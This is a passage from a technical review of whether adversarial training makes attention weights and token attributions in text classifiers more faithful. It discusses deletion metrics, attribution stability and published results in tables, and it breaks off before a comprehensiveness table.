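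| CNN (questions on news) | 0.765 | 0.779 | 0.776 | 0.614 | 0.771 | 0.784 |
| bAbI 1 (artificial stories) | 0.714 | 0.797 | 0.798 | 0.592 | 0.807 | 0.821 |
| bAbI 2 | 0.459 | 0.657 | 0.658 | 0.584 | 0.632 | 0.710 |
| bAbI 3 | 0.387 | 0.439 | 0.437 | 0.373 | 0.514 | 0.589 |
| SNLI (inference) | 0.764 | 0.812 | 0.815 | 0.569 | 0.792 | 0.818 |
| MultiNLI (inference) | 0.541 | 0.601 | 0.603 | 0.547 | 0.626 | 0.668 |

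Word AT raised the correlation on eight of the ten tasks, though by only 0.001 on 20 Newsgroups. The average across all tasks rose from 0.678 to 0.728. The largest gain was on bAbI 2, where accuracy also rose from 45.1% to 79.5%, so the vanilla model may not have learned the task. Without bAbI 2, the average gain is 0.033. Word iAT never differs from Word AT by more than 0.004, so making the perturbations readable barely changed agreement.

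Attention AT averages 0.752, which is higher than Word AT, but its correlation is higher on only five of the ten tasks, and most of its lead comes from SST. Attention iAT has the highest correlation on every task and averages 0.792. The table doesn't report variation between runs, which would help explain why two methods with apparently identical perturbations differ this much.

The SST figures are also uncertain. *Making Attention Mechanisms More Robust and Interpretable with Virtual Adversarial Training*, a follow-up by the same researchers, gives the vanilla correlation as 0.852 instead of 0.652, while the other SST figures it carries over are unchanged. One of the two values is probably a misprint. If 0.852 is right, Attention AT did not improve agreement on SST, and Word AT reduced it by 0.205.

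Adding random noise to the attention scores gave better task performance than Word AT on nine of the ten tasks and tied on the other. But attention and gradients were less correlated than in the vanilla model on eight tasks, so better task performance doesn't necessarily mean that they agree more.

### Adding unlabelled text

Kitada and Iyatomi's follow-up switched to virtual adversarial training and added unlabelled text. For the three single-text tasks, this text came from a general collection of sentences. For the other three, they removed the labels from half of the training data, which is why some correlations differ from those in the first study.

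| Task | Vanilla | Word AT | Word VAT | Attention AT | Attention VAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.852 | 0.647 | 0.779 | 0.852 | 0.898 |
| IMDB | 0.788 | 0.838 | 0.853 | 0.819 | 0.879 |
| AG News | 0.822 | 0.813 | 0.831 | 0.835 | 0.903 |
| CNN | 0.638 | 0.691 | 0.749 | 0.742 | 0.766 |
| SNLI | 0.741 | 0.757 | 0.758 | 0.769 | 0.784 |
| MultiNLI | 0.517 | 0.574 | 0.629 | 0.593 | 0.638 |

Word VAT, which perturbs the embeddings, beats Word AT on all six tasks, but only Word VAT was trained on the unlabelled text. Choosing unlabelled sentences similar to the labelled ones raised Attention VAT's correlation on SST from 0.898 to 0.927 but barely changed its F1 score (83.18 to 83.21).

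### Agreement with words that people marked

The follow-up also compares attention with human rationales, the passages that annotators marked as evidence for a film review's label. Two of its measures select the words with high attention and compare them with the marked words. Token F1 combines the share of selected words that annotators marked with the share of marked words that were selected. IOU F1 does the same for whole passages, counting a selected passage as a match if it overlaps enough with a marked one.

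The other measures use the full ranking. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen marked word has more attention than a randomly chosen unmarked one, so guessing gives 0.5. AUPRC summarises precision as one accepts more words down the ranking.

| Training | IOU F1 | Token F1 | AUPRC | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 0.011 | 0.097 | 0.326 | 0.563 |
| Word VAT | 0.018 | 0.100 | 0.349 | 0.581 |
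| Word iVAT | 0.019 | 0.102 | 0.350 | 0.582 |
| Attention VAT | 0.030 | 0.126 | 0.403 | 0.646 |
| Attention iVAT | 0.033 | 0.128 | 0.417 | 0.651 |

Perturbing embeddings improved agreement with human rationales only slightly, and that gain may come from the 150,000 unlabelled sentences, which the vanilla model did not have. Without a result for Word AT, the effect of the perturbation can't be separated from that of the extra data. Perturbing attention helped more, but the best model still ranks a word that people did not mark above one they did about a third of the time.

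Agreement with gradients and with human rationales did not improve in proportion. On IMDB, Word VAT achieved about 70% of Attention VAT's gain in correlation with gradients, but only about 20% of its gain in ROC-AUC against the rationales. Even a large gain in agreement with human rationales would be evidence that the attention weights are plausible, not that they are faithful.

### Why agreement is not enough

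In *Improving Prediction Performance and Model Interpretability through Attention Mechanisms*, Kitada (2023) aims to make several interpretation methods give the same basis for a prediction, because conflicting explanations undermine trust. This aim is sensible, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. For instance, attention and saliency would agree almost perfectly if attention missed the same clause that saliency missed in "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting".

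Agreement between attention and gradients can also rise simply because attention concentrates on one word, whether or not that word is the right one. Jain and Wallace hold the attention weights fixed when they compute gradients, and the follow-up adopts their evaluation. If each hidden vector depended only on its own word, a word's importance would be its attention weight multiplied by the model's sensitivity to that word. Take three words with sensitivities of 1, 2 and 3. With attention weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, their importance scores are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, and the correlation with attention is −0.80. If the weights change to 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the scores become 0.9, 0.1 and 0.15, and the correlation rises to almost 1.

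The effect is weaker in an LSTM because it mixes information between words. This fits Jain and Wallace's results on SST, where the average τ was about 0.4 with an LSTM and 0.69 with an encoder that processes each word separately. Kitada and Iyatomi observed that Attention AT tends to focus strongly on a few words, so the effect could explain some of its gain. Reporting how concentrated the attention was would help settle this. Researchers can also train attention to match an attribution directly, but then the match isn't independent evidence for either.

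### Does attention explain predictions at all?

The best argument against treating attention as an explanation is that very different attention weights can give the same prediction. For one negative film review, Jain and Wallace's model put most weight on "waste". They found other weights that emphasised "was" and left the predicted probability at 0.01. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, changed the attention weights in trained classifiers and found that gradients often predicted the effects better than the attention weights did.

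In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) reply that attention offers one explanation, not necessarily the only one. They also object that Jain and Wallace chose new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. Their most persuasive experiment gives fixed attention weights to a simple network that processes each word separately. On IMDB, this network had an F1 score of 0.863 with equal weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.905 with weights from an LSTM. Weights from a model trained to attend differently gave 0.700. The LSTM's weights therefore contain information about which words matter that is useful even to another model.

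This defence does not justify agreement with gradients as a goal, because Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that attention and gradients correlate poorly and don't think this settles the question. They also found that equal weights worked almost as well as learned ones on AG News (0.960 and 0.964) and 20 Newsgroups (0.934 and 0.942). They write that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", and by that standard two of Kitada and Iyatomi's ten tasks are of little use for judging explanations.

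Researchers still disagree about using attention weights as explanations. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) uses attention over sentences as an explanation and checks it by removing the sentences with the most weight. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) treats raw weights as insufficient evidence and recommends intervening on the attention heads.

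### From one attention layer to BERT

Kitada and Iyatomi left BERT to future work, and Bastings and Filippova note that the debate mostly concerns LSTMs with a single attention layer. Such a layer produces one weight per word, just before the classifier. BERT-base has 144 heads, each with a weight for every pair of tokens, which makes 360,000 weights for a 50-token text. These weights must be combined before they can be compared with 50 importance scores, and the result may depend on how they are combined. Because BERT's layers mix information between positions, a weight on the "hate" position is also not necessarily a weight on the word "hate".

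Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *SEAT*, came closest to repeating the test. They put a single attention layer on top of BERT and trained it with all six methods and one of their own. They measured how much the attention weights changed when they added a little noise to one token's embedding or replaced one word with a synonym. They did not examine BERT's own heads or measure agreement with gradients or human rationales. The changes are given as Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 (no change) to 0.69, with vanilla training first and Word AT second in each pair.

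| Dataset | Embedding noise | Synonym |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 0.024, 0.085 | 0.628, 0.004 |
| SST | 0.005, 0.267 | 0.315, 0.175 |
| Hate speech | 0.036, 0.170 | 0.491, 0.111 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 0.010, 0.510 | 0.585, 0.473 |

Word AT made the attention weights more stable against synonyms but much less stable against embedding noise, even though it trains on shifted embeddings. The predictions became more stable in both cases. A model can evidently become robust even when its attention doesn't, perhaps because BERT's final vectors are so similar that weighting them differently hardly affects the classifier. Still, 0.510 is a surprisingly large change for noise with a radius of 0.001 on a single token, and I would want to see it replicated.

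Hu and colleagues also ran deletion tests. Removing the most attended words from BERT's input changed the prediction by at most 0.005, after both vanilla training and Word AT. Keeping only those words changed the prediction less after Word AT than after vanilla training on all four datasets, for example by 0.0004 instead of 0.310 on SST. If the prediction barely changes with or without the attended words, attention has not identified anything the model needs, so the smaller change after Word AT does not show that attention improved. The scale of these scores is also unclear, since some results for recurrent networks exceed 5 and a difference between two probabilities cannot exceed 1.

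No published study appears to have compared BERT's own attention heads with gradients or human rationales after embedding-space adversarial training. Such a study would need to do more than reuse Kitada and Iyatomi's measure of importance, gradient-times-input, because it often missed planted shortcuts in BERT. Planted shortcuts would also let researchers check attention and gradients separately against a known answer.

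## Deletion tests on encoders trained with word substitutions

The best-known claim that adversarial training makes BERT more interpretable is based on a deletion test. But the training behind it replaced words with synonyms, whereas FreeLB, virtual adversarial training and SMART shift embeddings along gradients.

### Four scores for one sentence

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two scores that later work uses widely. Let p(x) be the probability that a model gives to its predicted class on text x, and let r be the tokens with the highest attributions. Then

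$$\text{comprehensiveness}=p(x)-p(x\setminus r),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=p(x)-p(r)$$

where x∖r is the text without those tokens and p(r) is the probability when the model sees only those tokens. A good attribution has high comprehensiveness, because the prediction suffers without r, and low sufficiency, because r is nearly enough by itself.

Both scores depend on how many tokens r contains. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) notes that this number is hard to choose when there are no human rationales to suggest a length. The area over the perturbation curve avoids the choice by averaging over several lengths. DeYoung and colleagues average over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens, while others remove one token at a time:

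$$\text{area score}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[p(x)-p(x\setminus r_{1..k})\big]$$

Here $r_{1..k}$ are the k highest-ranked tokens. The fourth score, fidelity, ignores probabilities and looks only at the predicted label. If the label first changes after C of the n tokens have gone, then

$$\text{fidelity}=1-\frac{C}{n}$$

This is the share of tokens left when the prediction flips. If it never flips, C equals n and the fidelity is zero.

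Suppose a model gives "I hate the dull movie" a 0.95 probability of being negative, and an attribution ranks the words "hate", "dull", "movie", "the", "I". Masking them cumulatively in that order lowers the probability to 0.80, 0.40, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.45. With "hate" and "dull" as r, the comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55. If the probability is 0.90 with only those two words as input, the sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05. The area score over all five steps is (0.15 + 0.55 + 0.50 + 0.50 + 0.50)/5 = 0.44. The prediction flips after two of the five words are masked, so the fidelity is 60%.

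A poor attribution might rank the same words in reverse order. The probabilities could then be 0.95, 0.94, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.45, which gives an area score of 0.13 and a fidelity of zero. Since the model is the same in both cases, the lower scores must come from the ranking.

### Higher area scores after substitution training

*Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (Yoo and Qi, 2021) trained BERT and RoBERTa with A2T, a fast way to generate adversarial texts. A2T ranks the words of a training text by the size of the loss gradient at their embeddings. It then replaces them one by one, choosing from the 20 nearest neighbours in a set of word vectors adjusted to bring synonyms together. Each replacement must have the same part of speech, the new text must stay similar in meaning, and at most 10% of the words can change. Training began with one ordinary pass through the data, followed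 by three passes that weighted the loss on original and adversarial texts equally.

A2T therefore uses the gradient only to choose which word to replace next, and every training input is a real text. Yoo and Qi place FreeLB and SMART in a separate family because those methods perturb embeddings. They also tested A2T-MLM, a variant that takes its replacements from BERT's masked-word predictions. These replacements fit the context well but may change the meaning.

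For the deletion test, they computed attributions with LIME, which masks random words in many copies of a text and fits a linear model to the resulting predictions. They used 1,000 copies for each of 1,000 test texts, removed up to ten words from each text, and divided the sum of the ten drops by 11. The table appears to give the results in percentage points. It also includes back-translation through German and SSMBA, two ways of adding training texts without an adversary.

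| Model and dataset | Ordinary | A2T | A2T-MLM | SSMBA | Back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, IMDB | 7.78 | 10.74 | 9.12 | 7.21 | 6.02 |
| BERT, MR | 33.43 | 34.25 | 32.17 | 32.21 | 0.39 |
| BERT, Yelp | 12.78 | 13.18 | 11.14 | 10.94 | 11.10 |
| RoBERTa, IMDB | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.26 | −0.04 |
| RoBERTa, MR | 0.01 | 0.45 | −0.12 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| RoBERTa, Yelp | −1.09 | −1.01 | −1.13 | −0.43 | −1.06 |

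A2T raised BERT's score on all three datasets, and neither kind of ordinary data augmentation raised it on any. This is some evidence that the adversarial texts mattered and not just the larger training set. But only the gain on IMDB is substantial. The gains of 0.82 on MR and 0.40 on Yelp are smaller than the losses from SSMBA, 1.22 and 1.84. Yoo and Qi trained each model three times but do not report how much these scores varied between runs. A2T-MLM raised the score on IMDB and lowered it on the other two, so the choice of substitutes can reverse the effect.

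Two other results in the table cast doubt on the measurement. Back-translation reduced BERT's score on MR from 33.43 to 0.39, although the model's accuracy was slightly higher than the ordinary model's (85.65% versus 85.40%). For RoBERTa, removing up to ten supposedly important words from MR reviews made almost no difference on average, even though these reviews are single sentences of about 20 words, and losing half of a sentence should usually matter whichever words are removed.

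Yoo and Qi suggest that RoBERTa may be less interpretable than BERT. Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, found a much smaller difference with KernelSHAP, which also estimates importance from masked copies of the text. On SST-2, when they masked tokens in the order KernelSHAP ranked them, the prediction flipped after 22% of the tokens for BERT and 25% for RoBERTa, compared with 61% and 67% in random order. The near-zero scores could therefore come from a problem with the evaluation or from how those particular RoBERTa models react to missing words.

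LIME makes the deletion results harder to interpret because it computes its attributions from masked texts, and the test then scores them on shortened texts. If A2T changed how BERT responds to missing words, both the attributions and their scores could change without any change in how the model processes complete reviews.

### Thirty-two retrained models

Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) tested the claim on a larger scale in *Robust Infidelity*. They started with BERT and RoBERTa classifiers for four datasets: SST-2 film reviews, tweets about climate change, and two collections of online comments labelled for toxicity, from Wikipedia and Civil Comments. They retrained each of the eight classifiers separately against each of four attacks, using half original and half adversarial data, to produce 32 new models. TextFooler and the genetic attack replace words with synonyms, and HotFlip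 uses gradients to choose its edits. The fourth attack, DeepWordBug, misspells words, so a quarter of the models learned from misspellings rather than word substitutions.

They ranked tokens by integrated gradients with a zero baseline and replaced them with the unknown-word token until the prediction flipped. The fidelity scores below are percentages for unmodified test texts.

| Model and dataset | Before | DeepWordBug | TextFooler | Genetic | HotFlip |
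|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2 | 49.1 | 49.9 | 45.4 | 46.4 | 47.9 |
| BERT, climate | 67.8 | 65.8 | 69.4 | 66.3 | 66.7 |
| BERT, Wikipedia | 30.4 | 64.3 | 62.8 | 41.2 | 62.4 |
| BERT, Civil Comments | 10.3 | 80.5 | 47.6 | 41.7 | 32.1 |
| RoBERTa, SST-2 | 45.5 | 49.2 | 47.6 | 42.0 | 47.7 |
| RoBERTa, climate | 72.2 | 72.4 | 68.8 | 72.3 | 69.7 |
| RoBERTa, Wikipedia | 11.8 | 51.4 | 47.4 | 28.0 | 61.3 |
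| RoBERTa, Civil Comments | 5.0 | 84.6 | 77.0 | 60.3 | 86.9 |

Crothers and colleagues conclude that adversarial training has no consistent effect on fidelity across datasets. That is right, but their results do show a pattern. Fidelity rose in all 16 toxicity models, often by a lot. In the other 16 models, it rose in seven and fell in nine, never by more than 3.7 points. On film reviews, the kind of text that Yoo and Qi used, BERT's fidelity fell after three of the four kinds of training.

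The large increases in fidelity on toxicity look more like a sign of a fragile classifier than of better explanations. A text whose prediction never flips scores zero, so a fidelity of 86.9% means that at least 86.9% of predictions flipped. For the original RoBERTa model on Civil Comments, only 6% did. After training against HotFlip, masking an average of 13% of the tokens flipped the prediction on nearly every comment.

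The same model had a fidelity of 1.0% on adversarial texts. It may have learned to give one particular label to any text with strange tokens, which would explain both figures. An ordinary comment would then change label as soon as an unknown-word token appeared, while an adversarial text would already have that label and keep it. Crothers and colleagues did not test this explanation, and some of the BERT models had higher fidelity on adversarial texts than on ordinary ones.

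### Why the scores mislead between models

Crothers and colleagues reject this way of comparing models for several reasons. One is the known problem that masked texts differ from the training data. They measured this difference by averaging the vectors from the encoder's second-to-last layer. On SST-2, where their sample texts averaged about 12 tokens, masking two important tokens moved the average vector well away from those of real texts. The size of this shift differed between BERT and RoBERTa.

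Their example is the phrase "The beautiful images and solemn words", from a positive review. Masking "beautiful", "images" and "solemn", the three highest-ranked words, lowers the probability of a positive label from about 99% to 72%. Masking two more raises it to 95%. If the other words are deleted instead of masked, "words" alone still gets 95%. The fidelity is zero because the label never changes, even though the ranking looks sensible and the largest drop comes where it should.

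Many predictions never flip, and the share varies by model. On Wikipedia comments, the original BERT and RoBERTa classifiers were about equally accurate, but 9% of BERT's predictions and 86% of RoBERTa's never flipped. This accounts for BERT's higher fidelity, 30.4 against 11.8. If both sets of figures come from the same texts, dividing each fidelity by the share of predictions that flipped gives the average for the texts whose predictions flipped. That average is about 33% for BERT and 84% for RoBERTa, so the order reverses.

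A model can also score badly because it is robust. About 91% of the Wikipedia comments are harmless, and removing words from a harmless comment rarely makes it toxic. A good classifier should therefore keep its prediction, and RoBERTa usually did. BERT's prediction flipped on 91% of texts, so in most cases it must have labelled a harmless comment toxic after enough words were removed.

Masking a word can have the same effect as an adversarial substitution. In a news item about a "recall vote" in Venezuela, replacing "vote" with "election" changed BERT's label from world news to business news, and so did masking "vote". The deletion test counts the label change from masking in the model's favor, but adversarial training is meant to prevent the same change when it comes from a substitution. Crothers and colleagues would therefore call the measured property "sensitivity to iterative masking"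 rather than faithfulness.

Even perfect attributions can score differently on two models. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) show this in *Normalized AOPC* with linear models of four features whose true contributions are known. In one model the contributions are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Removing the features in that order lowers the output by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, which gives an area score of 0.75. In the other, the contributions are 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and the score is 0.90. The second model scores higher only because it relies on fewer features.

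The area score also depends on how a model combines features. Removing one of two words changes the prediction if the model needs both, but not if either is enough. In Edin and colleagues' examples, the best possible area score is 0.60 for an "either" model and 0.925 for a "both" model.

This could easily distort a comparison between ordinary and adversarial training. If embedding perturbations make predictions depend on more words, as Ebrahimi and colleagues' findings on hidden layers might suggest, the area score would fall even with perfect attributions for both models. If substitution training instead made BERT rely on fewer words, the score would rise even if the attributions were no better.

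Edin and colleagues found such differences in real encoders. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible area score averaged about 0.3 for one RoBERTa model and 0.8 for one BERT model, so a score of 0.25 would be close to the maximum for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model. They list eleven published studies that compared models without accounting for these limits. One of them introduced REGEX, a training method that includes virtual adversarial training.

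Their remedy is to rescale the score so that the worst possible ordering of the words gets 0 and the best gets 1:

$$\text{normalised score}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{lowest possible}}{\text{highest possible}-\text{lowest possible}}$$

Finding the exact limits means trying every ordering, which is feasible only for very short texts. An approximate search with BERT took about a minute for a 100-token text and about ten minutes for 512 tokens. Rescaling changed the ranking of models considerably but did not remove every difference between them. On longer Yelp reviews, the best attribution method reached a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 on a BERT model and 0.44 on a RoBERTa model, both trained on IMDB. RoBERTa may therefore sometimes be harder to explain, although rescaling does not solve the problem that masked texts are unlike real ones.

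An experiment by Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, shows how much that problem matters. They gave a BERT film-review classifier a detector that recognised whether a text was complete, contained only the highlighted words, or lacked them. Complete texts went to the original classifier. For texts without the highlighted words, the new system gave the predicted class a probability of zero.

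With the detector, comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89 for attention-based explanations, while F1 on complete reviews stayed at 92.4. Even randomly chosen words scored 0.65 with it, more than LIME's 0.38 without it. Adversarial training does not include such a detector, but it does change how a model treats unusual inputs, so it could raise the score too, though by less.

Models can also differ by chance in which words matter to their predictions. Zafar and colleagues trained pairs of classifiers that differed only in the random starting weights of the layers above the pretrained encoder. The two models in a pair gave the same prediction for most inputs, but the words that mattered differed. For BERT on SST-2, they used integrated gradients to find the top-ranked quarter of tokens for each model. Of the tokens in at least one model's top quarter, an average of 53% were in both. A difference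 between one ordinary and one adversarially trained model therefore means little unless it is larger than the difference between two ordinary models.

### What deletion can show within one model

Within a single model, a deletion test can still rank attribution methods. In Zafar and colleagues' tests on IMDB reviews, BERT's prediction flipped after masking 10% of the tokens in the order given by KernelSHAP, 39% with integrated gradients, 46% with token saliency and 58% in random order. The model and its reaction to masked text were the same each time, so the differences must come from the order of the tokens. Edin and colleagues found that rescaling barely changed how attribution methods ranked. The correlation between their rankings before and after rescaling was between 0.81 and 0.99 for comprehensiveness, while for rankings of models it fell as low as 0.25.

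These comparisons are themselves biased toward KernelSHAP and LIME over gradients, because those two methods estimate a word's importance by masking words, as the test does. Beating a random order also does not show that a model has learned anything sensible, since every attribution method still beat random rankings when Zafar and colleagues replaced the trained classifier layers with random ones. The attributions may be accurate even then, because a random classifier also computes its output from the words.

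Fidelity can also help explain how an attack works. In models that had not yet been retrained, Crothers and colleagues found higher fidelity on successful adversarial texts than on ordinary ones in 29 of 32 cases. For BERT on SST-2, fidelity was 49.1 on ordinary texts and between 69.0 and 87.9 on adversarial ones. This is probably because an attack changes as few words as possible, so the wrong prediction depends on those words, and masking them restores the original label.

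One proposed fix is to add randomly masked copies of each text to the training data. Hsia and colleagues object to the related idea of removing important words and retraining, because the retrained model is no longer the one that needed explaining. This objection matters less when the aim is to compare training methods, since researchers could give the ordinary and adversarial models the same masked copies from the start. The score's limits would still differ between the two models.

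### Whether attributions survive a substitution

Another approach is to replace a few words with synonyms instead of deleting them, and check whether the attribution stays the same. A stable attribution may still be unfaithful, but a large change after a harmless edit is a reason to doubt the attribution.

Chen and Ji (2022), in *Adversarial Training for Improving Model Robustness?*, argue that a robust model should give the same prediction for the same reasons. They attacked models with TextFooler and PWWS, which both replace words with synonyms, and compared integrated gradients on each original text and its adversarial version. Their main measure is Kendall's τ between the two rankings of words. They also proposed FLAT, a training method that learns an importance score between 0 and 1 for every word in the vocabulary. FLAT penalises differences between the scores of a word and its substitute:

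$$L_{\text{imp}}=\sum_{i:\,x_i\ne x'_i}|\varphi_{x_i}-\varphi_{x'_i}|$$

where $\varphi_{x_i}$ is the importance score of word $x_i$ and $x'_i$ is the word that replaces it. When the trained model makes a prediction, it multiplies each word's embedding by the word's score.

The three numbers in each cell are for BERT after ordinary training, ordinary substitution training and FLAT.

| Dataset | Accuracy under TextFooler (%) | τ under TextFooler | τ under PWWS |
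|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 4.7, 5.6, 12.4 | 0.35, 0.33, 0.44 | 0.37, 0.37, 0.44 |
| IMDB | 3.8, 23.3, 28.4 | 0.38, 0.34, 0.46 | 0.36, 0.33, 0.41 |
| AG News | 11.8, 30.7, 32.3 | 0.39, 0.25, 0.45 | 0.28, 0.29, 0.30 |
| TREC (types of question) | 37.6, 40.0, 55.0 | 0.44, 0.52, 0.58 | 0.52, 0.45, 0.64 |

Ordinary substitution training made BERT's predictions more robust but usually made its attributions less stable. Agreement fell in five of the eight comparisons, rose in two and stayed the same in one. On AG News, accuracy under TextFooler more than doubled while τ dropped from 0.39 to 0.25. Agreement rose more often in older networks, in five of eight comparisons each for the LSTM and a convolutional network.

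One of the paper's examples shows that attributions can change while the prediction stays the same. An LSTM with substitution training labelled both versions of a positive review correctly, but its most important word was "treat" in the original and "is" in the adversarial version.

FLAT raised agreement in all eight comparisons for BERT. This is partly due to its design, since training gives a word and its synonym similar scores, which the model then uses to scale their embeddings. But FLAT also improved accuracy under attack, so the constraint affected the model's predictions as well as its attributions.

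Ivankay, Rigotti and Frossard (2023), in *DARE*, studied medical text, where a misleading explanation could do harm. Their attack, also called DARE, replaces words with likely alternatives from a masked language model suited to the field, searching for the replacements that change the attribution most without changing the predicted labels. For example, changing "happier" to "anything" in a patient's review of an antidepressant reversed the signs of many attributions, while the model's confidence stayed at 1.0.

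They compared ordinary training with two defences. One was A2T with substitutes from the same masked language models, which makes it close to A2T-MLM. The other, FAR, trains the model directly to keep its attributions steady:

$$(1-\delta)\,L(s_{\text{adv}})+\delta\,d\big[A(s_{\text{adv}}),A(s)\big]$$

A(s) is the attribution for text s, d measures the distance between two attributions, and δ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the balance (not a perturbation). The table gives the cosine similarity between attributions before and after the attack for ordinary training, A2T and FAR.

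| Dataset | Saliency | Integrated gradients | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer research abstracts | 0.67, 0.81, 0.84 | 0.06, 0.46, 0.65 | 0.66, 0.74, 0.86 |
| Drug reviews | 0.89, 0.91, 0.93 | 0.48, 0.49, 0.86 | 0.72, 0.78, 0.86 |
| Hospital discharge summaries | 0.35, 0.44, – | 0.00, 0.00, – | 0.70, 0.76, – |

A2T made integrated gradients much more stable on the cancer abstracts but hardly more stable on the other two datasets. Most of its other gains are also small next to the reported standard deviations, which are often between 0.1 and 0.4. FAR did better, as expected of a method trained on the quantity being tested, but Ivankay and colleagues give no FAR results for the discharge summaries. FAR also made saliency and attention more stable, which is more persuasive because it used only integrated gradients in training.

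The two studies disagree about ordinary substitution training, perhaps because they used different attacks. DARE tries to change the attribution while keeping the predicted label fixed, whereas TextFooler and PWWS try to change the label. When the label changes, some change in the attribution is appropriate because the model's computation has changed too. The studies also used different encoders and kinds of text.

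Neither study trained a model on shifted embeddings, which might give different results. A model could learn to keep its output steady under FreeLB's small shifts and still change its output sharply when a whole word is replaced or deleted.

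## Token attributions after virtual adversarial training

*Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (Li, He and colleagues, 2023) provides the fullest test of attributions in BERT after training with embedding perturbations. Its training method, REGEX, adds virtual adversarial training and two other losses to ordinary fine-tuning, and it raised many deletion scores substantially. It remains unclear how much of the increase comes from the perturbations, and how much reflects better attributions.

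### The four losses in REGEX

REGEX minimises a weighted sum of four losses:

$$L_{\text{class}}+0.01\,L_{\text{grad}}+0.5\,L_{\text{vat}}+0.01\,L_{\text{match}}$$

The classification loss is the only one that the ordinarily fine-tuned baseline uses. The gradient penalty is the length of the input gradient plus the length of the weight vector:

$$L_{\text{grad}}=\left\|\frac{\partial L_{\text{class}}}{\partial X}\right\|_2+\|\theta\|_2$$

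To first order, adding 0.01 times the gradient's length to the loss is the same as single-step adversarial training with a radius of 0.01 over the whole text.

The virtual adversarial loss is SMART's perturbation penalty, with the same radius of 0.00001 but two ascent steps instead of one. As with SMART, the penalty may therefore mostly reduce the effect of dropout. The gradient penalty corresponds to a larger perturbation than the virtual adversarial loss does.

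The matching loss makes BERT's attention agree with integrated gradients. For each training text, REGEX computes integrated gradients for the correct label and masks the 15% of tokens with the lowest scores. It then compares two sets of attention weights with the attributions, one from the full text X and one from the masked text X̃:

$$L_{\text{match}}=\mathrm{KL}\big(a(X)\,\|\,\mathrm{IG}(X)\big)+\mathrm{KL}\big(a(\tilde X)\,\|\,\mathrm{IG}(X)\big)$$

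Here a is the average attention that the first position gives to each token. If "I hate the movie" has attributions of 0.1, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.2 and the attention is 0.25 on every word, the first term is 0.30. The term falls to zero when the attention equals the attributions, even if the attributions do not faithfully explain the prediction.

### Deletion scores and random tokens

Li and colleagues trained BERT-base on six sets of reviews: SST, IMDB, Yelp, and three sets of Amazon reviews (digital music, pantry goods and musical instruments). They ranked words by attention, scaled attention, gradient-times-input, integrated gradients and DeepLift. Scaled attention multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight. DeepLift compares each neuron's activation with its activation on an all-zero input and ranks the words by the difference.

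They used versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness in which higher scores are better. Each score is a share of the drop in probability that a blank input causes. Suppose a model gives its predicted class a probability of 0.95 on the full text, 0.80 on the top-ranked words alone, 0.65 on the text without them and 0.45 on a blank input. The blank input lowers the probability by 0.50. Keeping only the top-ranked words preserves 0.35 of that 0.50, so sufficiency is 0.70. Removing them loses 0.30 of it, so comprehensiveness is 0.60. If another model differs only in giving 0.65 on the blank input, its scores are 0.50 and 1.00. Training can therefore change both scores by changing the probability a model gives on a blank input.

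Scoring randomly chosen tokens provides a partial control. In *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) found that attributions often scored higher on out-of-domain text than on text from the training domain. For a BERT model trained on Yelp reviews, DeepLift's comprehensiveness was 0.16 on Yelp, 0.21 on SST and 0.23 on IMDB. Random tokens scored 0.12, 0.17 and 0.19, so DeepLift's lead was 0.04 on all three datasets. Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend trusting an attribution method only if it beats random tokens, and trusting it more the larger the gap.

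The main results for REGEX include scores for random tokens, which can be subtracted in the same way. On SST, DeepLift's sufficiency rose from 0.42 to 0.71 while that of random tokens fell from 0.38 to 0.30, so DeepLift's lead grew from 0.04 to 0.41. On musical instruments, integrated gradients rose from 0.17 to 0.58, but random tokens rose from 0.16 to 0.52, so the lead grew only from 0.01 to 0.06. When the same model labelled pantry reviews, integrated gradients again scored 0.58, and random tokens scored 0.56.

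In the next two tables, each pair of numbers gives the result for ordinary fine-tuning, then for REGEX. The random column shows the score itself, and the other columns show the lead over it. The first table is for sufficiency:

| Dataset | Random tokens | Scaled attention | DeepLift | Integrated gradients | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.38, 0.30 | 0.13, 0.38 | 0.04, 0.41 | 0.03, 0.19 | 0.04, 0.18 |
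| IMDB | 0.32, 0.34 | 0.23, 0.48 | 0.04, 0.46 | 0.04, 0.19 | 0.14, 0.17 |
| Yelp | 0.23, 0.35 | 0.09, 0.47 | 0.06, 0.47 | 0.02, 0.18 | 0.08, 0.24 |
| Digital music | 0.34, 0.50 | 0.22, 0.23 | −0.03, 0.16 | 0.05, 0.12 | 0.00, 0.05 |
| Pantry | 0.25, 0.55 | 0.21, 0.24 | −0.06, 0.27 | 0.02, −0.03 | 0.11, 0.01 |
| Instruments | 0.16, 0.52 | 0.18, 0.30 | 0.05, 0.30 | 0.01, 0.06 | 0.02, 0.06 |

The second is for comprehensiveness:

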